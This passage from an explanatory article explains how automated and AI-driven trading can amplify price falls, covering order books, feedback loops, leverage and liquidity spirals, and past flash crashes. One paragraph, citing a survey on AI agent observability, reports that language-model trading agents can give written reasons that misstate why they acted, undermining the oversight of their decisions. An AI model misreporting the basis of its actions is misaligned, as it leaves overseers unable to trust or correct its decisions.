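# How AI-driven trading can destabilise markets: simulators, herding and flash crashes

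## What is automated trading, and how much of it uses AI?

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets by computer programs, which send orders to an exchange without a person typing in each one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025) trace the practice back at least twenty years. They say the catalyst was trading platforms' adoption of application programming interfaces, which let a trader's software exchange messages directly with the platform's. Some trading programs follow a simple rule. Others base their behaviour on patterns in data, and a small number now run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Orders from all these programs reach the same markets and move prices there.

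### The order book

An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price on an exchange. An offer to buy is a bid and an offer to sell is an ask. Both are limit orders, meaning that the sender names the worst acceptable price and waits. A market order names no price: the exchange fills it at once against the best standing offer, then the next best, until the order is complete. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

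| Shares wanted | Bid price | Ask price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $100.00 | $100.05 | 400 |
| 500 | $99.95 | $100.10 | 600 |
| 700 | $99.90 | $100.15 | 900 |
| 1,500 | $99.80 | $100.20 | 1,200 |
| 2,000 | $99.50 | $100.30 | 2,000 |

A fund now sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares. The first 300 sell at $100.00, the next 500 at $99.95, the next 700 at $99.90 and the last 500 at $99.80. The fund receives $199,805, which is $195 less than if every share had sold at the original best bid of $100.00. The best bid is now $99.80, a fall of 20 cents, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. A price change caused by a trade itself is called price impact. It often fades as new bids arrive, but it can persist if other traders suspect that the seller knew something and lower their own bids.

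The size of the impact depends on market depth, which is how much traders can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount. In the table, buyers will take 1,500 shares within ten cents of the best bid. If every bid were for half as many shares, the same sale of 2,000 shares would run through the first four prices and stop at $99.50, a fall of 50 cents instead of 20. Depth in real order books is also uneven, so an order that the market absorbs easily on a quiet morning can move the price sharply on a bad afternoon.

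Much of the depth in a modern market comes from market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell and who earn the gap between the two prices, here five cents a share. The gap compensates them for two risks. The first is that a market maker who has just bought from the fund may have to hold the shares while their price keeps falling. The second is trading with someone better informed. When news breaks, a quote that was fair a moment ago becomes a bargain for whoever reaches it first, and economists call the resulting losses adverse selection. Foucault and colleagues explain that speed helps market makers cancel outdated quotes sooner but also helps other traders trade against those quotes sooner, and some studies find that the second effect is larger.

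Firms usually defend against either risk by quoting a wider gap, offering fewer shares or cancelling their quotes altogether, all of which reduce depth. Depth therefore lasts only as long as certain firms are willing to keep quoting, and those firms may be few. On Euronext, the pan-European stock exchange, six algorithmic trading firms account for more than 70% of trading activity.

### Four kinds of automation

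Foucault and colleagues sort trading algorithms by purpose: making markets, exploiting price gaps between related assets, betting on private information, and reducing the cost of large trades. Market stability depends at least as much on how a program arrives at its orders and how many of the decisions behind them a person still makes.

Fixed-rule execution algorithms split a large order into smaller ones to limit its effect on the price. If a pension fund sold one million shares in a single market order, it would push the price down steeply. The simplest algorithm spreads the sale evenly over time, selling about 2,560 shares a minute over the 390 minutes of a US trading day. Another sells a fixed percentage of the volume everyone else is trading. The fund's manager decides which share to sell, how many and by when. The program chooses the exchange, the order type and the timing of each order,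 and it responds to the market only in ways that a programmer wrote down. This makes it predictable, but it can still do harm. An algorithm that follows volume sells faster when trading is heavy, and trading is often heavy because prices are falling.

**High-frequency market making.** A market-making program decides what prices to bid and offer, how many shares to quote, and when to cancel. Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu all run such programs across many markets and revise their quotes rapidly as conditions or their own holdings change. Staff choose the model and the risk limits, but nobody approves the individual trades. Arbitrage programs work at similar speeds. For example, E-mini futures and the exchange-traded fund SPY both follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. When one moves before the other, fast traders buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive, which closes the gap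 in a few milliseconds. These trades keep related prices in line, but they also carry a fall in one market into the next.

**Strategies learned from data.** In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a function f to past examples that record both the inputs X (such as recent orders or a company's accounts) and the outcome Y (such as the share's return over the next five minutes). It searches for the f that minimises the expected squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²]. The result is a forecast, and a person can still write a fixed rule for acting on it, such as buying every share offered at the best ask when the forecast is a rise.

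Reinforcement learning automates that last step as well. The program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Foucault and colleagues illustrate it with an investor who divides money between a risky asset and a safe one. At first the algorithm tries many different splits in each situation and keeps a running score of how each turned out. Over time it experiments less and more often picks the split with the best score. Nobody has to tell it how returns behave, but its designers choose the reward and the information it can act on (only the last price, or the whole price history), so much of what it learns depends on them. The Royal Bank of Canada uses a reinforcement-learning system it built, Aiden, to execute large orders.

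A **language-model agent** is a large language model given tools and the authority to make or carry out trading decisions. It can make judgements that would otherwise fall to a fund manager. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that read market data, write an investment thesis, decide how much to buy and place the order. Some of them trade with real money. An early system, FinMem, paired one model with a layered memory. Later systems are organised like a trading firm, with analyst, researcher, trader and risk roles that debate before any order is placed.

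According to Ren and colleagues, existing oversight of trading programs assumes that an inspector can read the logic behind a decision, that the firm's own books record everything the program carries over from one day to the next, and that a tested version will do the same thing again when given the same inputs. Language-model agents break all three assumptions. Their written reasons can misstate why they acted, they keep beliefs in memory between sessions, and their decisions may differ when they are run twice on identical inputs. The assumption about readable logic was doubtful even before these agents existed, because the output of many machine-learning models is hard to explain.

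The two newest kinds of program also differ in how they respond to gains and losses. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, that a reinforcement learner changes its behaviour in response to the payoffs it has received. A language model reasons from its prompt and from patterns in its training text, so a loss does not by itself make it more cautious. The distinction is useful but no longer always holds, because some developers now tune language models directly on trading rewards.

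Goldstein (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's forum on central banking, distinguishes AI from earlier financial technology by its autonomy, meaning that AI agents can make their own decisions. High-frequency market-making programs have had a narrow form of this autonomy for years, but firms can now delegate a wider range of decisions, including why to place an order as well as when. One trade may also involve several kinds of program. A language-model agent might pick the share, an execution algorithm might split the order into smaller ones, and a market maker's program might take the other side.

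### How much trading is AI trading?

The most widely quoted figure comes with a claim by Anand and colleagues that algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" already makes up 60–70% of equity volume in the United States and other major markets. They credit Foucault and colleagues, but the market-share chart in that work covers algorithmic trading of every kind. It uses data that Goldman Sachs published in 2018 and ends in 2016. Foucault and colleagues treat the growing use of AI as a separate development, which they illustrate with a rising count of patents on algorithmic and high-frequency trading that mention AI. That count does not measure trading volume. The 60–70% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much share trading was automated about a decade ago, including by simple programs that split a pension fund's order into equal parts, and not as an estimate of how much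 trading uses machine learning today.

Somewhat better evidence on machine learning comes from a survey by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets of proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. The firms reported that between 80% and 100% of their algorithms relied on machine learning. This figure covers one small country and measures the share of algorithms, not the volume they trade. Foucault and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether the machine learning only supplies forecasts to programs with hard-coded rules or whether some of the programs learn strategies for themselves.

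Asset managers use AI less directly in placing orders. In a survey of 150 employees at such firms by the consultancy Mercer, 48% said their institution used machine-learning models and 26% said it used generative AI. More than half of the hedge funds in a BarclayHedge survey used machine learning to develop strategies, particularly to generate ideas and construct portfolios. A model that suggests ideas to a portfolio manager can still push many funds towards the same shares, but it does not react to a falling price within a millisecond.

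The UK has the longest-running official series on financial firms' use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), put the figure at 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). These percentages cover AI in general, most of it unrelated to markets, so a bank with a chatbot and no trading desk counts as an adopter. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the leading front-office use is customer support (74%), and the leading risk and compliance uses are fraud detection (58%) and credit-risk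 modelling (54%).

The 2026 survey also found that 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents but only 2% allow them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times's coverage. Fewer than one firm in ten expects agents to execute trades within the next year. The figure on trades is the firms' forecast, not a measure of current practice.

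About 100 regulated firms completed the full survey, and they reported on themselves. The 2% result therefore represents about two firms, and one different answer would have changed it by half. The share of firms is also a poor proxy for the share of trading when a few firms can account for most of the activity, as six participants can on Euronext. If one large trading house let its agents act autonomously, it would barely change the survey result but might have a large effect on the market.

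凤凰网 adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This probably refers only to agents that form their own view of what to buy, since market-making programs at such firms issue and cancel quotes far faster than any person could approve them. Together, the figures suggest that automation is pervasive and that machine learning is a common part of it, at least among specialist trading firms. Trading by autonomous language-model agents still looks rare.

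These numbers don't measure how the programs affect prices. For that, whether automation amplifies price moves and whether it synchronises traders matter more than whether a program is labelled AI. In the example, the fund's sale lowered the best bid by 20 cents. Any program with a rule to sell after a fall of that size could amplify it by selling into a book that had already lost 2,000 shares of bids. The original book held bids for 5,000 shares, enough to absorb one seller of 2,000. Three such sellers, synchronised because their models drew the same conclusion from the same data, would use up every bid.

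## How can automated selling make a price fall feed on itself?

Many automated rules sell when prices drop, and their sales push the price down further. Let x be the initial fall in per cent, k the amount that automated rules sell for each 1% fall, and λ (lambda) the percentage by which each unit sold lowers the price. λ is high when market depth is low. The initial fall triggers sales of kx, which lower the price by a further λkx per cent. The feedback gain, g = λk, is the further percentage fall that each 1% fall causes.

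If a price falls by x, and the automated sales this triggers push it down by a further gx, that second fall triggers more sales. When each fall is g times the one before, the successive falls are x, gx, g²x, g³x and so on. When g is below 1, the falls shrink and add up to x/(1 − g). When g is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit.

Suppose funds sell $2bn of shares for every 1% that an index falls, and every $1bn sold lowers the index by 0.3%. Each 1% fall then causes a further fall of g = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6%, so an initial 1% shock grows to a total fall of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. By then the funds have sold $5bn, which caused 1.5 of the 2.5 percentage points.

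The final fall grows faster than the gain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the fall from 2% to 2.5%, but raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5% to 10%. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives the same formula for a market in which AI advisers manage clients' portfolios, and checks it by simulating the selling round by round. A gain of 0.8 multiplied the shock by 5, and a gain of 0.95 multiplied it by 19.89, against a predicted 20. The simulation confirms the algebra but does not measure the gain in any real market. In the same derivation, g rises in proportion to the sellers' share of the market, so there is a critical share, lower in thinner markets, beyond which falls no longer settle by themselves.

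### When depth falls along with the price

If market makers withdraw half their quotes after the third fall, each $1bn sold lowers the index by 0.6% instead of 0.3%, and g doubles to 1.2.

| Fall | Depth unchanged | Depth halves after the third fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the shock) | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.52% |
| 6 | 0.08% | 0.62% |
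| Total so far | 2.38% | 3.53% |

A decline that was dying out starts to grow again, even though the funds' rules have not changed and there has been no further news. Unless the exchange halts trading, the decline ends only when the funds have sold everything their rules require or buyers arrive. If the funds had to sell $10bn in total, they would have sold $3.2bn at the earlier market depth. Selling the remaining $6.8bn would push the index down another 4.1%, leaving it about 6% down.

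The formula assumes that each extra billion sold moves the price by the same amount. In a widely used alternative, price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Kohli uses this rule in the main simulation and finds that cascades limit themselves, because the gain shrinks as unabsorbed selling piles up. Even in a harsher version, with proportional impact and a selling rule for every adviser, the estimated gain reached only 0.06 when the advisers held 20% of the market. The 0.6 in the worked example is therefore an illustration, and probably far too high for an ordinary day. But impact in the model also rises with recent volatility, so a gain estimated over years of trading may be a poor guide to the gain on a single very volatile afternoon.

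### The rules that sell after a fall

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell at the market price once the price has dropped to a chosen level. These orders make k uneven, because a falling price triggers none of them for a while and then triggers many at once when it reaches a level that many investors happened to choose.

Osler (2002), in *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, looked for this feedback in exchange rates. In order records from the Royal Bank of Scotland, executed stop-loss sales cluster just below round numbers and stop-loss purchases just above them. If these orders propel the price, it should move unusually fast after crossing a round number, and it did. In the 15 minutes after a crossing, the dollar–mark rate moved 0.061% on average, compared with 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary number, and the move was larger at round numbers in 51 of 58 ten-day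 periods. The difference is consistent but small, and the evidence is indirect, since Osler studied prices from 1996–98 and inferred where the orders lay from one bank's records of 1999–2000.

Normally, only the customer and the bank holding a stop-loss order know about it. Osler points out that this secrecy could make a cascade worse, because other traders may mistake the triggered sales for selling by someone who has bad news, and sell as well.

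**Volatility targets** tie a fund's holdings to how much prices have been moving. A common version multiplies the normal holding by the ratio of target volatility to estimated volatility, capped at one. Suppose a fund's target and estimated volatility are both 1% a day. Like the advisers in Kohli's model, it updates its estimate of variance (volatility squared) by giving a weight of 94% to the old estimate and 6% to the latest squared return. After a 4% fall in one day, the variance rises from 1 to 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 16 = 1.9, and volatility rises to about 1.38%. The fund can now keep only 1/1.38, or 73%, of its normal holding, so it sells more than a quarter of its shares. A 4% rise would have increased the estimate by the same amount, so funds with volatility targets also sell into sharp rallies, where their selling restrains the move.

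Borrowing creates a stronger response. Kerry, Lewrick and Schmieder, in *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales*, describe a hedge fund that has 20 units of its own money and borrows 80, so its 100 units of assets are five times its own money. A 5% loss leaves it with 95 units of assets and 15 of its own money. To get back to five times, it must sell 20 units and hold only 75. Each 1% fall therefore makes the fund sell 4% of its original assets. If it held ten times its own money, it would have to sell 9%.

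The fund may have chosen that ratio itself, or its lender may enforce one. A margin call is a lender's or broker's demand for more cash or collateral when the assets behind a position lose value. A fund with no spare cash has to sell something. It may sell whatever is easiest to sell instead of the asset that fell, which spreads the selling pressure to another market.

Risk limits can force a firm to sell even if it has lost nothing. Many firms cap their value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. When prices become more volatile, the estimate rises, and a firm already at its cap has to reduce its holdings. Kerry and colleagues cite research on the market turmoil of March 2020 which found that lenders were still willing to fund hedge funds. The funds' own risk limits seem to have constrained them instead.

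Each of these rules is defensible for the firm that follows it. A fund that ignores its losses may fail, which would also lead to forced sales. Even with these rules in place, a fall does not always become a spiral. In an April 2026 assessment, the IMF listed forced selling, margin calls, investor withdrawals, option sellers and leveraged exchange-traded funds among the forces that could amplify a fall. It also found that markets had so far remained orderly after war broke out in the Middle East, even though share prices had fallen and bond yields had risen sharply.

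### Why each sale moves the price further in a crisis

Selling rules account for k. The other factor in the gain, λ, depends largely on market makers, who have good reasons to offer to buy fewer shares when prices are falling fast. A market maker who expects to hold shares for a minute faces twice the usual risk if prices are moving twice as much. The simplest way to restore the usual risk is to offer to buy half as many shares, which halves depth and doubles λ, as in the table. Adverse selection can reduce the size of the quotes further.

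The market for US government debt is normally among the deepest in the world, but Kerry and colleagues note that in March 2020 its depth fell sharply relative to the size of trades, leaving it less able to absorb even routine flows. Foley, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Contagious Margin Calls*, found much the same in stock markets around the world during the pandemic, where depth dried up almost overnight. They trace the withdrawal of global liquidity suppliers to margin requirements rising by over 300%, which meant that a firm needed more than four times as much cash to carry the same position.

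*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) gives the best-known model of this connection. Market liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell an asset, and funding liquidity is how easily they can obtain money. The traders who supply market liquidity need funding to do it, and lenders set their terms partly according to how liquid the asset is. A fall in either kind of liquidity can therefore reduce the other.

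The model contains two spirals, a loss spiral and a margin spiral. Suppose the lender requires the hedge fund to cover 20% of its position with its own money. If the fund has 20 units of its own, it can hold a position of 100. A loss of 5 leaves it with 15 units of its own and a position of 95, but it can now hold only 75, so it has to sell 20. In the loss spiral, this sale lowers the price, which causes further losses. If the lender also reacts to the turbulence by raising the requirement to 25%, the fund can hold only 60 and has to sell 35. In the margin spiral, the extra selling makes prices more turbulent, which gives lenders grounds to raise the requirement again.

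Lenders who can tell that an asset's price is low only because buyers are temporarily scarce have a reason to ask for less margin, since the price will probably recover. The spiral occurs only when lenders cannot tell a shortage of buyers from bad news about the asset, or when they set margins mechanically from recent price swings.

The two factors in the gain, k and λ, are not independent, because margin calls increase k and also drive market makers away, which increases λ. If each rises by half, the gain g rises from 0.6 to 1.35, and a market that would have settled no longer does.

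### Risk that the market creates for itself

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside a system, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates or amplifies. Endogenous risk appears wherever people react to their environment and their reactions change that environment. Danielsson and Shin argue that it does the greatest damage in financial markets.

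The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, illustrates how a movement can feed on itself, as a price fall can. On its opening day in June 2000, it swayed so violently that some pedestrians clung to the rails. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and these pushes should cancel out when people walk at random. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment. That pushed it further and made them adjust again, long after the gust of wind that started the sway had passed. In later tests, the engineers found that the sway increased only slightly as more people walked onto the bridge, up to 156, but increased sharply when ten more joined them. The feedback formula has a similar threshold at g = 1, and a market can approach it without obvious warning in its daily price moves.

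According to Danielsson and Shin, conventional risk management treats a market like roulette, where the bets don't affect the outcome. They think it is more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. The roulette view does little harm in calm markets where firms hold varied positions, but it fails when many firms hold similar positions and must sell under similar conditions. A bank that estimates its possible losses from quiet years is using data from a time when price falls triggered little further selling. It may badly underestimate how far prices can fall when each drop triggers much more.

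Unlike the people on the bridge, someone in a market usually stands to profit by doing the opposite of the crowd, in this case buying while others sell, so the analogy is imperfect.

### Traders who push the other way

Value investors buy more of an asset as its price falls further below what they think it is worth. Arbitrageurs buy an asset that has fallen relative to a close substitute. If these traders buy an amount b for each 1% fall, net selling is k − b and the gain becomes g = λ(k − b). In the worked example, with λ at 0.3 and k at $2bn, their buying changes the effect of a 1% shock as follows.

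| Bought per 1% fall | Feedback gain | Final fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| $1bn | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| $2bn | 0 | 1.0% |
| $3bn | −0.3 | 0.8% |

Buyers can prevent a runaway fall even if they buy less than the sellers sell. After depth halves, λ is 0.6, and purchases of just over $0.33bn per 1% fall bring the gain back below 1, though the final fall could still be very large. A negative gain means buyers reverse part of the shock. This is useful if the shock was a single badly executed order, but if it was real bad news about company profits, their buying only delays the price's adjustment.

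Standing orders can supply some of this buying automatically, so automation does not always amplify a price move. A take-profit order, the reverse of a stop-loss, instructs a dealer to buy if the price falls to a chosen level or to sell if it rises to one. These orders cluster exactly at round numbers, and Osler found that the dollar–mark rate turned back 59.3% of the time when it reached a round number, compared with 54.8% at arbitrary levels.

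The same firm can also switch from buying as prices fall to selling. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models a market with value investors and with financial institutions that must keep their value-at-risk below their capital. The institutions are not averse to risk itself, so they cut their holdings only because of the limit. When they have ample capital, they buy as prices fall, and volatility is lower than news alone would make it. As losses use up their capital, the limit constrains them more, until a lower price leads them to sell and volatility rises above that level. Because the rule stays the same throughout, predicting whether the institutions in this model will calm a fall or deepen it requires knowing how much they have already lost as well as which rule they follow.

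Buyers can be missing when prices look most attractive. Some have used up their capital as prices fell. Others cannot tell whether the sellers were forced to sell or had information about the asset, or they expect a lower price in an hour and wait. Yet firms rarely all face the same pressure at once. Kerry and colleagues find that most hedge funds either hold their leverage steady or raise it as their assets grow and cut it as their assets shrink. Both patterns imply selling after losses. But within a single quarter, some types of fund were reducing their leverage while others were increasing it, and deleveraging large enough to show up in aggregate data was relatively rare.

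### What speed changes

Faster trading by itself makes the fall quicker but not deeper, because the total fall, x/(1 − g), doesn't depend on how long each round of selling takes. With a gain of 0.6, a 1% shock becomes a 2.5% fall whether each round takes a day or a tenth of a second. Ten rounds complete more than 99% of the fall, which takes two trading weeks in the first case and one second in the second.

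Faster selling can still deepen the fall by changing λ, k or b. New bids take time to arrive, so a quick sale has fewer bids to absorb it than a slow one. Kohli assumes 5% of the unabsorbed selling clears each day. At that rate, and with proportional impact, spreading a sale over ten days instead of one reduces its peak effect on the price by about 20%.

In Kohli's full simulation, slower selling mainly helped with a rule that cuts holdings once total losses reach 15%. Price impact fades in that model, so a slower sale reduces the total loss. For volatility targets, giving clients different settings worked better, possibly because these targets react mostly to turbulence that the sellers did not cause. The opposite would be expected if price impact were permanent. A 5% fall in one day adds 25 to a sum of squared returns, while five daily falls of 1% add only 5, so a volatility target would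 react less to the slower decline. The loss-triggered rule would not benefit, because the total loss would be the same.

The same simulation compared AI advisers, which checked risk daily and traded at once, with a traditional automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client monthly. Severe five-day falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the AI advisers. Speed does not explain the whole gap. The AI advisers also traded more after large market moves, because that is when clients open the app, and the traditional adviser's monthly reviews were staggered across clients. The estimate is also imprecise. With advisers holding 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

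The effect on k comes through incentives. Danielsson (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that the first firm to sell gets the best price and the last may not survive. If rivals can react in seconds, a firm that waits for confirmation risks selling at a worse price, so firms have reason to set their programs to sell on weaker evidence. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. That prediction depends on how the programs respond. A program that classifies a shock as minor may hold its position or buy, which would stabilise the market as quickly as another program could disrupt it.

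Buyers vary much more than sellers in how quickly they can act. A pension fund whose investment committee meets monthly can help end a slide that lasts three months, but it cannot buy during one that lasts ten minutes. In a very fast fall, buying comes only from orders already in the book and from firms whose programs can buy without human approval. Many of those firms are market makers that cut back their quotes when volatility rises.

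## What did algorithms do in past flash crashes?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep price fall that has no matching news and largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-documented one began in US share-index futures on 6 May 2010 and reached individual shares within minutes. Researchers still disagree about its cause. Episodes from 2007, 2014, 2025 and 2026 help narrow down the possible causes, although not all fit the definition. One unfolded over several days, and in another prices rose sharply before falling back.

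### 6 May 2010

The official account of the 2010 flash crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. They published their final findings on 30 September 2010. Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets all day on 6 May. According to the report's summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main indices were already down over 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

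At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1bn, as a hedge for shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company could instead have sold the contracts as a single block or managed the sale itself, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

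High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally carry. From 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold the exchange-traded fund SPY, which also fell about 3%.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders mostly traded with one another. In the worst 15 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A program that sells 9% of recent volume would respond to those 27,000 contracts by selling about 2,400 more, twelve times the number the high-frequency traders had added. By then the bids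 in the E-mini order book were worth about $58m, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in those few seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

The trouble in individual shares was only starting. Many market makers had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so staff could check the data for errors and see how much risk the firm had taken on. Some came back with wider quotes and others withdrew. Market orders then used up the remaining bids and reached stub quotes. These are placeholder offers, at a penny or $100,000, that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept.

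Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, according to TraderPlanet. After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled those trades. They were a small part of the afternoon's trading, since over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But the cancellations gave market makers another reason to stay out of a crash. A firm that bought a share at 70% below its earlier price and resold it near the normal price could have its purchase cancelled while the sale still stood.

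### The dispute over the cause

The official report gives the mutual fund company's sale a central role, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that the findings had not convinced everyone in the business. The company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. According to the official report, the company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while investors taking longer-term positions sold more than 80,000 net between them. The program sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, mostly while prices were rising, so it sold more during the recovery than during the fall while following the same rule. The size of the sale cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

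Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined that shortage using records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade on Thursday 6 May and the three previous days. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These 16 traded heavily but held few contracts, both on the three earlier days and during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not set off the crash, but did not take on the larger holdings that would have absorbed the sale either. No program had to malfunction or change its strategy for this to happen. Never holding more than a few thousand contracts was harmless on Monday because other buyers soon took the contracts over, but those buyers were missing on Thursday afternoon.

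Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), also titled *The Flash Crash*, reanalysed the crash with added data on the large seller's trades. They found that arbitrage between E-mini futures and SPY broke down shortly before the low point. While arbitrageurs were active, they spread the selling across both markets, which pushed SPY's price down but gave the E-mini more buyers. Once they stopped, buyers in the E-mini had to absorb the sale alone. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. It fits the official timeline, in which the two prices fell together until 2:44 and the E-mini's steepest fall came a minute later.

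In 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. His program kept large sell orders a few steps above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved, so they looked like heavy selling but rarely traded. Prosecutors alleged that on 6 May 2010 these orders were worth $170m to $200m, made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book, and were altered or replaced more than 19,000 times.

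Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not establish how much of the crash he caused. He cancelled his spoof orders at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, considered it highly unlikely that the orders caused the crash. At most, they probably helped to lower prices and discourage buyers earlier in the afternoon.

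Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the crash. A large, price-insensitive sale began in a nervous market, intermediaries passed the contracts around without keeping them, and an outlet into the share market closed at the worst moment. It is least certain whether a slower sale would have avoided the crash. The earlier five-hour sale suggests it might have, but the market was calmer that day.

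### August 2007: many funds with the same positions

Speed had much less to do with the losses of quantitative hedge funds in the week of 6 August 2007. These funds used statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short, that is, to borrow and sell in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Because the two sides roughly balanced, a general fall in the market should have done the funds little harm. But several well-known funds lost heavily that week, including on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the S&P 500 was rising.

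Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. It lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained 5.92% on Friday. With the borrowing that Khandani and Lo assumed for such funds, the gains and losses were four times as large, so the three-day loss was about 27%.

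Their explanation begins with one or more large funds closing their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Suppose such a fund owns share A and has sold share B short. To get out, it sells A and buys B, so A falls and B rises. Every other fund with the same positions loses on both. Some of them then sell A and buy B as well to limit their losses. An index containing both shares may hardly move.

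This is crowding, which means that many traders hold the same positions, whatever their reasons. The funds did not need to copy one another or know of one another's trades. The evidence is indirect, because a simulated strategy can show that positions of this type lost money but not who sold. Friday's rebound supports forced selling as the explanation rather than bad news about the companies, which would have had a lasting effect on prices. The episode took four days, long enough for managers to meet and decide which positions to cut.

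### October 2014: a fast move with no single cause

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government debt fell by 0.16 percentage points and then returned to roughly where it had started. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so this was a sudden rally followed by a reversal. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but the staff of five US agencies found no news to explain the twelve-minute swing and identified no single cause in their joint report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

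According to the report, market depth had been falling before the swing began. Banks that normally made markets widened the gap between their bids and offers, and at times some stopped offering bonds for sale. Firms trading with their own money, most of them using automated systems, accounted for more than half of the trading. They kept the gap narrow but quoted smaller amounts. Anyone watching only that gap would have thought the market healthier than it was, because the best price applied to far fewer bonds.

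Nobody has found a single large trade comparable to the 75,000-contract sale in 2010. Investigators had detailed records of who traded, so a dominant buyer would have been hard to miss. A more likely explanation is that many moderate purchases moved the price because the order book was thin. If so, a fast market may be able to move a long way without a large trade, a forced seller or an error. That is worrying, but one episode is little evidence of how often this happens.

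### October 2025: forced sales of crypto positions

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that evening. Bitcoin, which had traded above $122,000 earlier in the day, dropped below $105,000 and then recovered part of the loss. The tariff announcement set off the fall, and the way exchanges close loss-making positions helps to explain its depth.

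Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no end date. A trader who puts up $1,000 as margin and takes a $20,000 position loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 5%. Before the loss gets that large, the exchange's software takes over the position and sells it immediately, without a phone call asking for more cash. The 14% fall in bitcoin wiped out the margin behind any position larger than about seven times the trader's own money, unless the trader added cash in time.

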